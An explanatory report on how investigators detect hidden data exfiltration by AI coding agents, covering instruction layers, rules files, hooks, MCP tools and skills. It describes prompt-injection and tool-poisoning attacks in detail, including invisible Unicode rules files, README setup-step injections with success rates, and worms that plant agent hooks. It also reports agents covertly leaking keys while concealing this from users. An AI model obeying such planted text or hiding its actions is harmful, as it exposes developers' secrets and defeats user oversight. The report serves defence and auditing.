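# Detecting hidden data exfiltration by AI coding agents, and auditing agents configured in layers

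## Coding agents, their instruction layers and hidden exfiltration

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and calls tools to carry out a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and xAI's Grok Build. A developer starts the agent in a project folder and types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through it, sometimes over dozens of steps. In NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, the defining feature of such agents is that they act with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. Unless a sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) limits its access, an agent can therefore open anything the developer can, including source code, passwords in configuration files and the keys to a company's servers.

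The model usually runs on the vendor's computers, so an ordinary session steadily sends project data over the internet. An improper transfer can go out in the same traffic. In July 2026, for example, *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, by the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026), showed that Grok Build was uploading whole code repositories, including unopened files.

Exfiltration means sending data off a machine to someone its owner has not agreed to share it with. To find it in a coding agent, an investigator has to establish what left the machine and what caused it to leave. The cause can be harder to establish, because the vendor, the developer's employer, the makers of add-on tools, the project's contributors and the user can all write text or settings that steer the same session.

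### One task, step by step

The model receives and returns text, and cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The harness, the program around the model, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. A tool is a function the harness offers the model, such as reading a file or running a shell command, and a tool call is the model's structured request to use one.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a session that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts".

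1. The harness joins the request to the vendor's system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), the definitions of the available tools and any earlier conversation, and sends all of it to the model. The model returns a call to run the project's tests. The harness runs them on the developer's machine and sends back the output, which contains three failures.
2. The model calls for the contents of `auth.ts` and of the matching test file. The harness reads both from disk and returns them.
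3. The model calls for an edit to `auth.ts` and then for another test run. All three tests pass.
4. The model returns a short message with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Anthropic counts each round trip as a turn, which makes four here. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the final answer. Anthropic's narrower sense is more useful to an investigator because the input changes on every round trip. The assembled prompt is the full text that the model receives in one turn, after the harness has joined all the sources.

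In step 2, the agent sent the contents of two source files off the machine, which was fine because the model needed the code to fix it. The agent sent the same text again in steps 3 and 4. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole conversation with each request, partly so that the server doesn't have to store anything for customers whose terms forbid retention. Repeated copies of one file in an agent's traffic are therefore normal.

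The harness is also an ordinary program with its own access to the disk and the network, and it can act without a tool call from the model. Hooks and usage reporting both work this way. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a set point in a session, such as after every file edit. An action on the developer's machine may therefore start in the model's output or in the harness's own code, and an action that starts in the harness may not appear in the conversation.

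### The layers and their intended order

An instruction layer is one source of instructions or settings for a session. The table lists the layers from highest intended authority to lowest. It is a composite because the details of these layers differ between vendors.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | The model's developer, through training | Nobody, as plain rules; the developer may publish the behaviour it aimed for |
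| Vendor's system prompt and program | The vendor | Anyone, where the vendor publishes the code; only the vendor, for text and switches on its servers |
| Organisation settings | The employer's administrators | Administrators, and users who look for the files on their machines |
| Tool descriptions and skills | The vendor, or whoever made the added tool or skill | The model; the user, on inspection |
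| The user's request | The user | The user |
| Project files such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and rules files | Anyone who can change the repository | Anyone with a copy of the repository |
| Content read during the task | Anyone whose text the agent opens: authors of web pages, bug reports, packages | Anyone who looks, though often nobody does before the agent |

Agents get many of their added tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting to outside tools and reading their descriptions. A skill, whose rank is the least certain in the table, is a packaged set of instructions that loads only when the user invokes it or the model judges it relevant.

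OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, gives the most detailed ranking. Root rules come first, and no message can override them. Next come system-level instructions from OpenAI, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users, and finally "guidelines", which context alone can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level, or the later one if both are at the same level. Codex passes project files to the model as a user-level message and places the user's typed request after them, so the request should take precedence under this rule.

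In OpenAI's scheme, a system or developer message lists and documents the available tools, which would give a tool's description high authority even when a stranger wrote it, although the tool's results have none. Bolin adds that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so MCP servers must supply their own safeguards. MCP servers can also change their list of tools during a session.

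Public documentation for both Codex and Claude Code describes the order in which project and personal files load. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, as it stood in May 2026, Codex first reads one global file from its settings folder in the user's home directory. It then goes from the project's root down to the folder where the developer started it, takes at most one file from each folder, and joins them in that order. Later text overrides earlier text, so the file nearest the starting folder should take precedence. Codex stops adding files once the total reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default, so long files near the root can prevent it from loading the files that should override them.

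According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads an organisation-wide policy file, then the user's personal file, then the project's shared CLAUDE.md, then a private local file for that project. It too joins the texts instead of replacing one with another. Files in subfolders load later, when the model reads something there, so the instructions can grow during a session, whereas Codex fixes its chain of files at the start. Claude Code also keeps notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions and loads the first part of them each session. It ignores AGENTS.md unless a CLAUDE.md file imports or links to it, so two agents in the same folder can work from different instructions.

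Nothing mechanically enforces this ranking. OpenAI trains its models to follow it, but acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md text as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between contradictory rules. The same applies to the organisation's policy text, even though individual users cannot exclude it. But if an administrator blocks a command in Claude Code's managed settings, the program will not run it, whatever the model outputs. An employer that writes "never read the credentials folder" in a policy file is therefore relying on the model to comply, and would have to deny access to the folder in the settings to enforce the rule. Precedence can still fail in other ways.

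Even within a single vendor's layer, some instructions are easier to inspect than others. OpenAI publishes Codex's built-in instructions in an open repository, but its server controls the content of the system message, and OpenAI acknowledges that developers and users may not know the message exists. Project-level instructions are readable but easy to miss. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found that seven inserted rules files into the prompt without notifying the user.

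An auditor therefore needs the effective configuration, not just the files in a folder. The effective configuration is everything that governed a given session: the assembled prompts, settings, permissions, tool versions, model version and any flags the vendor set on its servers.

### What counts as hidden exfiltration

Hidden exfiltration by a coding agent means that data leaves the machine, the task does not need it to leave, and nobody has told the user.

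The first, egress, is any network traffic leaving the machine, wanted or not. It is the easiest to check but the weakest as evidence, because a cloud agent cannot work without it. cereblab concedes that any such agent must send code to its server to act on it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in cereblab's comparison of several agents, Claude Code and Codex did not send a bundle of the whole repository but did send the files they opened. An allowlist, which lists the only network destinations an agent may contact, cannot rule out an unwanted upload, because it has to include the vendor's own servers and the upload may go there.

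Whether the task needed the data is a matter of judgement, because no task comes with a list of the files it requires. NVIDIA argues that nobody can confidently map the flow of data for a given request in advance, since the agent will probably take a different path each time. An agent that opens a configuration file full of database passwords while repairing a login test may have had a sensible reason. Investigators avoid this ambiguity by giving the agent a task that requires no files, or by planting a canary, a unique fake secret, in a file unrelated to the task. If the canary turns up elsewhere, they know that content from the file was transferred.

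The condition about telling the user is the most open to dispute, because a vendor can point to a privacy policy that lets it use customer data to improve its models. cereblab answers that such a broad notice does not document a specific upload mechanism. This seems the right standard, since a notice should count only if a careful reader could have predicted the transfer from it. It is harder to prove that no such notice exists, and cereblab limited its claim to the installation script and the quick-start material, the only places it searched.

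The data may also belong to someone other than the user. An employer might install a hook that copies every session to a company server for security review. If the company owns the machine and its contents, this copying is not exfiltration, even if the developer doesn't know about it. An investigator who found that traffic would need to ask the administrators about it before drawing a conclusion.

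### Three origins that look alike

A transfer that meets all three conditions can have different causes. It may be a feature that the vendor built and did not disclose, as with the Grok Build uploads. In that case the code is in the harness, perhaps with a switch on the vendor's servers, and the model need not be involved.

It may instead come from a third party who planted an instruction. Prompt injection is text placed in material the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Lee and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker's words enter the prompt, for instance through a rules file, from indirect injection, where they are in a web page or document the agent reads. In four of the eight agents they tested, the researchers achieved what they call "global data exfiltration" without any action or approval by the user. These demonstrations show that such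 attacks were possible in 2025, but not how often anyone had used them.

The remaining possibility is that the behaviour was trained into the model, in which case the tendency lies in the weights and no file or prompt contains the instruction. OpenAI forbids its models to accumulate data or credentials as a goal of their own. This rule is evidence that OpenAI takes the risk seriously, but not that any model has done it.

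An undisclosed feature, a planted instruction and a trained tendency can look the same from outside, because in each case the same program, running under the same user account, opens a file and makes an encrypted connection. They differ in what the behaviour depends on. An undisclosed feature should change with the program's version and the vendor's server settings, a planted instruction should stop having an effect when someone removes the text, and a trained tendency should persist when the same model is used in a clean project. Causes can also be mixed. NVIDIA quotes a Cursor system prompt with an instruction to prefer pull requests (changes proposed to a project, often by outsiders) as a source of information, so the vendor's own instruction led the agent to text that strangers could write.

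Traces seldom reveal the intent behind an upload. The same upload could serve debugging or the collection of training data, or it could serve no purpose if an engineer left a test feature on. cereblab proved that Grok Build transmitted repositories and that the server accepted them, but explicitly did not claim that xAI trained models on them. Willison (2026) wrote after xAI had disabled the feature and had still seen no official explanation for the uploads.

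Investigators use three kinds of evidence. A transcript is the harness's record of a session's messages, tool calls and results. It is the best evidence of what the model requested, but it may omit what the harness did without the model requesting it. File and process records from the operating system show which program opened which file and which commands it started, whether or not the harness logged them. Network traffic shows what left the machine and where it went. Its content becomes readable if the investigator runs an intercepting proxy, a program that decrypts and records the machine's outgoing traffic before passing it on.

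## Hidden instructions in project files

Project files are among the easiest layers for a stranger to change. A contributor can add a sentence to a repository, and if the maintainers accept it, everyone who later copies the repository receives it. Their coding agents may act on the sentence, although the users never typed it and may never have read it.

### How a file becomes an instruction

The harness adds rules files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md to the prompt, so they reach the model without anybody opening them. A contributor's rule about uploading log files appears in the same place and form as one about indentation.

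The agent usually opens a README itself when the user wants a project installed, because it contains the setup steps. Under OpenAI's ranking, a file opened this way has no authority of its own. But a user who types "get this project running" wants the agent to follow the setup steps, which gives those steps some of the user's authority. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the "Trusted Executor Dilemma" in *You Told Me to Do It*. An agent could avoid malicious READMEs by ignoring all READMEs, but it would then be of little use for installing software.

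Instructions also spread by copying. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) reports that rules files spread through developer forums, pull requests to popular projects, and starter templates. Rules files also often survive a fork (a copy of a repository under another account). Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found two distinct hidden attacks in the READMEs of GitHub's two million most-starred repositories, and each also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. They also searched issues, comments and pull requests for hidden text addressed to AI. Their classifiers kept 13,141 items, of which 60% consisted entirely of text from the projects' own templates. The account that posted a suspicious instruction may therefore not have written it, so an investigator needs the version history of the file it came from.

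Files in a repository differ in what has to happen before they do harm.

| Files | What acts on them | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rules files, READMEs and the documents they link to | The model | The model reads the text and complies |
| Hooks, settings and definitions of MCP servers | The harness | The user opens the project and, in current versions of Claude Code, accepts a warning |
| Tests, build files and setup scripts | The operating system | The agent runs them, often because the user asked it to |

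A model that refuses suspicious instructions therefore gives no protection against a hook.

### The Rules File Backdoor

In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security published an attack called Rules File Backdoor. As Karliner describes it, the researchers wrote a harmless-looking rules file for Cursor and hid further instructions in it using invisible Unicode characters. Some Unicode characters, such as joiners and marks that set the direction of text, don't show on the screen, but the model still receives them. When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page, the agent added a script tag that loaded code from an attacker-controlled site.

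According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the rules file's visible text was about good HTML practice. The hidden text presented the script as a security measure and company policy, and instructed the assistant not to mention it. Cursor and GitHub Copilot added the script and did not mention it in their replies.

Karliner writes that the attack leaves no trace in the chat history or coding logs. That may be true of the assistant's reply, but anyone who read the finished page's file would have found the script tag. Karliner also argues, plausibly, that a similar rule could make an agent write code that leaks passwords and keys, but the published example only planted a script and did not exfiltrate data.

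Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained this after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub gave much the same answer on 12 March, the day it received the report. On 1 May, however, GitHub (2025) cited Pillar's research when it announced a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. GitHub advises readers to open such a file in an editor that displays the characters and check whether they are necessary.

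The warning does not cover visible characters that look like others, as the maintainer of the file-transfer tool curl told a reader in daniel.haxx.se's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025). In a rules file, a look-alike letter could make a web address that looks familiar lead to someone else's site.

Invisible characters seem to be rare outside demonstrations. Nakibly and Babo found them in only 1,777 of their two million READMEs, and nearly all had an innocent explanation, such as emoji or Persian spelling. Only one README used them to address an agent, asking it to praise a contributor's commits. Of the 107 repositories whose READMEs contained hidden text addressed to AI, 105 put it in HTML comments, which GitHub does not display but an agent receives in the raw text. These comments included two attacks, neither of which stole data. One told language models to buy a digital token, and the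 other told coding agents to run a long download and training job without asking the user. The census excluded rules files and could not count instructions in plain view.

### ReadSecBench: instructions in plain view

Kao and colleagues tested instructions that a reader could see. Their benchmark, ReadSecBench, has 500 READMEs from GitHub projects with at least ten stars, 100 for each of Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. An annotator added a step to each README's setup or requirements section that would send a private file off the machine under an ordinary pretext, such as a backup or synchronisation with the team. Two other annotators checked that the step looked plausible there.

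The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent had a terminal, file access and a network connection. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if private data actually reached an outside server, which is stronger evidence than the model stating that it intends to send the data. Each experiment used 200 of the READMEs, and the researchers averaged the results over three random draws. The highest reported success rate was 85%.

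Direct commands worked most often, in about 84% of cases according to *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*, Help Net Security's article on the paper. Suggestions led to more refusals, and the agent sometimes skipped them as optional. Appeals to teamwork or company policy fell in between. Neither the instruction's position in the file nor the project's programming language made much difference.

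The agent also followed links from the README to other documents. Help Net Security reports a success rate of about 91% for an instruction two links away, which is higher than the paper's headline figure. In a smaller experiment with seven trials for each combination, the result depended on the requested action. The table gives the number of successes for each combination.

| Requested action | In the README | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
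|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the file through an application | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy it to a server from the command line | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Email it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With so few trials, a difference of one or two is not meaningful. The gap between email and the other two actions is much larger, and Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email, but not equivalent file operations, as risky. They also recommend that agents follow at most one level of links. By their own figures, the attack would still be almost as effective under that limit, because an instruction one link away worked at least as well as one in the README.

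The evidence for other models is weaker. The researchers gave Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simulated environment with functions that would leak data, and counted any call to one. The rates ranged from 46% to 79%, but no data left a machine. In a separate test, the open-source agent OpenDevin found the right file and issued the command to send it, but failed only because its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Investigators should therefore look for attempted commands as well as completed transfers.

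The paper also tested whether people notice such instructions. Fifteen participants from a European university, most of them graduate students in technical subjects, each reviewed three READMEs to improve their clarity. The researchers deliberately did not mention security. None of the participants identified the planted step. In 53.3% of the reviews they reported nothing unusual, and in 40% they objected only to grammar or phrasing. The result is good evidence that casual readers miss these instructions, but it gives little indication of how well a security reviewer would do.

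Automatic scanners raised many false alarms. One that looks for executable code flagged 90% of the poisoned READMEs and also 90% of the clean ones, since setup instructions are full of commands. Another, whose list of forbidden words included "test" and "hello", flagged 70% of the clean ones. Asking GPT-4o a short question about whether the file was safe worked much better. It flagged 90% of the poisoned READMEs and no clean ones, but it caught only 30% of the attacks when the instruction was in a linked document. All of these rates are multiples of 10%, so the samples may have been small. Kao and colleagues conclude that no defence was reliable, which their figures support better for linked documents than for READMEs themselves.

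### What newer models do

The models in ReadSecBench date from 2024 and 2025, and researchers have since tested newer ones on different attacks. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put code that steals a secret into the test and build files of 20 real repositories, then ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times. The attack succeeded if the secret reached a mock server, which happened in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% when the user asked it to install the project, 14.8% for adding a feature, and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Running the tests was also the riskiest task for Codex with GPT-5.5, for the open-source agent OpenCode with GPT-5.4, and for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

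The harmful part was code, and the agent only had to run the tests as the user had asked, so these figures do not mean that GPT-5.4 obeys 45.5% of planted instructions. The rate was lower when the agent was fixing a bug, probably because that involves more selective reading and less blind execution.

In the same study, adding security rules to the prompt made the agent warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce successful thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run. A warning in the transcript therefore does not prove that the data stayed on the machine. Very short, vague requests lowered the rate of successful theft. The paper attributes this both to the agent doing less and to it exploring more, which are hard to reconcile. Because the user's phrasing can change the outcome, one clean run does not show that a repository is safe.

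Current models seem to resist conspicuous orders. In one session from *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found, in a project's sample data, a request to enable remote access. The model called it a social engineering attempt and continued its work. That is a single example, but Nakibly and Babo found similar resistance when they replayed 43 real attacks from issues and pull requests against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks, and the other four carried out none. Many of these attacks were crude and used forged system notices to claim special authority.

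Attackers can write more effective hidden instructions. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) explains that crude instructions work less well in a long rules file because so much ordinary text surrounds them. The study used optimised text instead and reports consistently high success in making agents recommend nonexistent software packages, whose names an attacker could then register. None of these studies measured how often a current model would carry out a plausible setup step like those in ReadSecBench.

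### Hooks and settings

Claude Code can read project settings from a file in the repository, so that a whole team shares the same configuration. The file can define hooks, and any contributor with commit access can edit it. In 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu tested this by adding a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session (*Caught in the Hook*, 2026). Claude Code displayed a general prompt about trusting the folder, which said that Claude Code might execute files with the user's permission. The researchers accepted, expecting a second prompt before any command ran, but the calculator opened immediately.

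A second test used the project's list of MCP servers, which includes the commands that start them. The researchers added a setting that approved all the servers in advance, so their command ran before the user could read the trust question. They also found that project settings could redirect the agent's traffic to a different server.

Anthropic fixed the problems before the researchers published. In August 2025 it made the warning about hooks clearer, but a user who accepts the warning still lets the project's hooks run. In September 2025 it stopped MCP servers from starting before approval. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 as vulnerable to running a project's code before the user had accepted the trust dialog. An investigator examining an old session therefore needs to know which version was running.

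Such a command can be easier to find than a sentence addressed to the model, because it has to be in a known file under a known heading. But few people look there. Donenfeld and Vanunu observe that developers tend to see these files as metadata and review them less strictly than code.

### Harmful code that arrives at run time

Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), a security research programme, published a demonstration in June 2026 in which the final harmful command was not in the repository at all. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe how it worked when a user asked Claude Code to get the project running:

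1. The agent read ordinary setup notes and installed the project's Python package.
2. The package refused to work until someone had initialised it, and its error message named the command for doing so.
3. The agent ran that command to fix the error, which started a setup script.
4. The script looked up a text record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and executed what the record contained.

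The DNS record held an encoded command that connected the machine to the attacker's server and gave the attacker a shell with all the developer's permissions, including access to any passwords and keys in the environment. The developer saw two lines of routine output. The attacker could replace the command at any time by editing the record, without changing the repository's history.

Hall and Engelbrecht seem to overstate their case when they say that every file in the repository passes review and that no scanner would catch the attack. The final command is not in the files, but a reviewer can find the line in the setup script that executes whatever an outside server returns, and that line is reason enough to stop. The attack does get past a review that searches only for known malicious code, and past an agent that judges a command by its name without opening the script behind it. Hall and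 Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. They describe a working proof of concept but give no success rate and no case of real attackers using it.

### Worms in agent configuration

Criminals have used agent configuration in real malware. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) analyses Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through public package registries such as npm and PyPI, and its variant Miasma. The infection begins when a developer installs a malicious package whose installation script runs automatically. The worm then searches the developer's home folder for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other agents, and adds a hook that starts the malware with every session. It keeps the existing hooks, so the agent still works normally. The malware collects credentials and uses stolen GitHub tokens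 to copy the altered configuration into other repositories.

For tools that take instructions from text files, the worm instead writes a request to run the malware silently and not mention it to the user, much as Pillar's researchers had done the year before. In Cursor, it creates a rule that applies to every file and every conversation. The worm can therefore run the malware through either the harness or the model, and a model that refused the written request would not stop the hook.

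Tenable describes several traces an investigator can look for: an unfamiliar command among the session-start hooks, an `index.js` file directly inside the user's `.config` folder, a new Cursor rule with unlimited scope, and traffic to a server that imitates Anthropic's. A comment in the malicious package also contained requests about weapons of mass destruction, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to analyse the file. Tenable advises treating such a refusal as suspicious. Its analysis establishes what the code does but doesn't show how many machines it infected.

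More variants are likely. Datadog Security Labs reported that source code for the Shai-Hulud framework appeared on GitHub on 12 May 2026, and that several people copied it before GitHub removed it.

### What a review of the files can find

Review works best when dangerous changes have a recognisable form. Tenable recommends requiring approval for any change to agent configuration, as many teams already do for build workflows. It also recommends recording a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for each configuration file so that any later change can be detected.

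| Sign in the files | How a reviewer finds it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | A scan that lists characters by their Unicode numbers | Whether they have a legitimate use, as most do |
| HTML comments | Reading the raw text instead of the web page | Whether the author meant them for people or for agents |
| A new hook or changed setting | Comparing versions or hashes | What the program named in the hook does |
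| A script that executes downloaded text | Reading every script that the setup steps call | What the outside server will send |

A hash check shows only whether a file has changed since someone recorded its hash. If the project began from a poisoned template, the file was already compromised at that point. A review of the repository also misses hooks in the developer's home folder, where the Mini Shai-Hulud worm puts them.

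A malicious instruction written as a plausible sentence in plain English is much harder to detect. A legitimate README might ask developers to send a diagnostic file to the project's support server, and an attacker could write the same sentence with a different address, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by grammar or formatting. The reviewer has to know who controls the address, what the file contains and whether the project needs it.

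Automatic classification does not remove that work. Nakibly and Babo reviewed 1,864 repositories whose READMEs a classifier had flagged, and 94% contained nothing aimed at agents. In issues, comments and pull requests, their stronger classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and people confirmed 32 of them. It gave 11 other real attacks a milder label. All of these texts were hidden, so their concealment could at least draw attention to them.

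## Hidden behaviour in tools, extensions and skills

A developer who adds a tool to a coding agent adds both text and code. The text is the tool's description, which becomes part of the assembled prompt. The code runs when the model calls the tool, and sometimes as soon as the editor or agent starts. A malicious description works by getting the model to send the data. Malicious code can send the data without the model, and can return a correct answer while copying the input elsewhere.

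### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means placing instructions for the model in a tool's description. The security company Invariant Labs disclosed the attack in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a test with a tool that added two numbers and also accepted a free-text note. The description told the model to read two files from the user's disk and copy them into the note. The files were Cursor's list of MCP servers, which can contain the servers' passwords, and a private key for logging in to other machines. The description also told the model to hide this from the user by explaining the arithmetic instead. Cursor's agent complied and sent the files' contents to the tool's server.

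Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded view of the confirmation window left out the key.

In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email tool as well as the malicious adding tool. The malicious tool's description claimed that all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email somebody else, it used the trusted tool to send the message to the attacker. The model didn't have to call the malicious tool, because the tool's description was already in the prompt. An investigator who examines only the tools a session used would therefore miss the malicious one.

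A transcript that keeps full tool arguments will contain evidence of both attacks, such as the stolen key in the note or the wrong address on the email. The reason for the model's behaviour may be missing from the transcript, because it is in the tool's description, not the conversation. Invariant Labs, which sells protection against such attacks, gave no success rate and tested only Cursor, so these tests are weak evidence about current agents.

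### Code that returns a correct answer

The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark mail service. The security company Koi found that the package's author had copied Postmark's official MCP server and published it under the same name on npm. The early versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, contained one extra line of code that sent the author a blind copy (BCC) of every message.

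A session with this version would have gone as follows:

1. The model requests a call to the email tool, with a recipient, a subject and a text.
2. The harness records the request and passes it to the tool.
3. The tool adds the hidden recipient and gives the message to Postmark.
4. Postmark accepts the message, and the tool reports success.
5. The harness records the success.

The transcript is accurate, but it contains nothing from step 3, when the theft happened. Records of network destinations would probably not help either, because the user's machine contacts only Postmark, which delivers the blind copy. Koi recommends searching the email logs for the extra recipient.

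The same theft leaves different evidence when the instruction is in text. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill with instructions to add an attacker's address to the blind-copy field and not to mention it. In this case the model fills in the field, so the address should appear in the recorded arguments.

Google's open-source security team also classed version 1.0.16 as malicious, according to OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. The number of victims is less certain. Koi guessed that the author received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and assuming that a fifth were in use. Paubox reports only 1,643 downloads in total, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 a week. After Koi contacted him, the author deleted the package without explanation, but this did not remove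 copies already installed.

Some hidden code runs without the model calling it. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports on a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for code editors on the Open VSX marketplace. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. It tried to give the attacker remote access to the machine, and it sent out the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or keys. The rest of the file looked like the standard extension. A transcript would contain no record of this, since neither the user nor the model had to do anything. According to Cursor, the copy was available in its marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 and affected at most 5,000 users.

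### CodeAudit AI

CodeAudit AI is an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) that offers AI code reviews. In October 2026 Zargarov, a researcher at the security company Akamai, reported that the extension uploaded code even when nobody had asked for a review.

The findings came mainly from static analysis, which means reading a program's code without running it. This is possible because the editor installs an extension's code on the user's own machine. Zargarov traced how the data moved through the program:

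1. When the extension starts, it registers a listener that stays active for the whole session and receives every edit to every ordinary file open in the editor.
2. For each edit, the listener collects the inserted and deleted text, the file name, the full project path, the time and an identifier for the user.
3. It classifies the edit as typing, deletion or pasting.
4. If the user has pasted more than about 50 characters, the extension sends the pasted text and the details about it to a fixed server address for "similarity analysis".

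The extension checks for the user's consent when the user requests a review, but Zargarov found that the automatic upload skips this check. A recording of network traffic could have shown a paste leaving the machine, but not that the extension had a consent check that the upload skipped.

The extension also kept a file on the user's disk containing the code the user had typed, pasted and deleted. At start-up, on a schedule and whenever the user switched Git branches, the extension sent project details such as the repository's address, folder structure and dependencies. All of its traffic used unencrypted HTTP, so anyone along the network path could read the code and the login tokens. An investigator could therefore read them without an intercepting proxy.

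This fits the definition of hidden exfiltration fairly well. The extension uploads data without a request for a review. Zargarov found no published documentation of what it collects, and the repository it linked to was unavailable. Zargarov accepts that some of these functions might support legitimate features, and separating pasted from typed text would make sense in a tool that looks for copied code. What the operator did with the uploads cannot be determined from the extension's code. Confirming that a particular developer's code left the machine would also take more than the extension's code; it would take a record of the upload.

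### Replacement after approval

A review covers only the version the reviewer saw. Invariant Labs calls it a "rug pull" when a server changes its tool description after the user has approved it. The command that starts a tool can also change after approval.

In mid-2025, Cursor asked users to approve an MCP server the first time it appeared in a project's configuration. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that Cursor attached this approval only to the server's name. They demonstrated the problem in four steps:

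1. They added a server with a harmless command to a shared repository.
2. A user opened the project and approved the server.
3. They kept the name but replaced the command with one that gave them control of the user's machine.
4. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and ran it again every time the user opened the project.

Charikov and colleagues at Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the problem, but the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to the server's configuration, even an added space, now triggered a new approval prompt. Cursor confirmed the flaw in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025).

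The fix protects the configuration text, but the program that the text refers to can still change. If the command runs a script, somebody can edit the script without touching the configuration. If the command requests the newest release of a package, the author can publish a malicious release, as happened with postmark-mcp. Requesting a specific version helps only partly, because the package's dependencies can still change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes one such server that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks.

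A skill's behaviour can change when the content it links to changes. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a harmless skill that sent agents to a web page for further instructions. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reports that AIR changed the linked content after the skill had passed its checks. These included scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, according to Constantin (2026) in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. By AIR's own count, the skill reached 26,000 agents. Criminals have also used delayed changes. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity Labs found that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code that stole credentials.

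In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the public MCP registry in August 2026 and found 8,900 servers with more than one published version. In 40.6% of them, a description or a destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. The remote address of 370 servers had moved to a different host. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so an investigator cannot use it to find out which tool description a model received on a given day.

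### How common malicious tools and skills are

Kraishan also searched the code of 14,353 MCP servers for text patterns typical of tool poisoning and found none. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it searched. Because it found no matches, Kraishan could not measure how accurately the scanner detects this kind of attack.

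Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the MCP servers that the security company OX Security had flagged as suspicious contained tool poisoning or prompt injection. This doesn't contradict Kraishan's result, because the 22% is a share of suspicious servers and doesn't measure how rare those are. OX Security also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, which suggests that most attackers don't build trust with a clean version first. Some of those servers may have had clean versions before OX Security began watching.

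Researchers have better figures for skills. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They first searched the scripts for suspicious patterns and used GPT-5.2 to look for manipulative instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. Two researchers reviewed the 762 cases flagged as suspicious and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. The registries later removed all 157.

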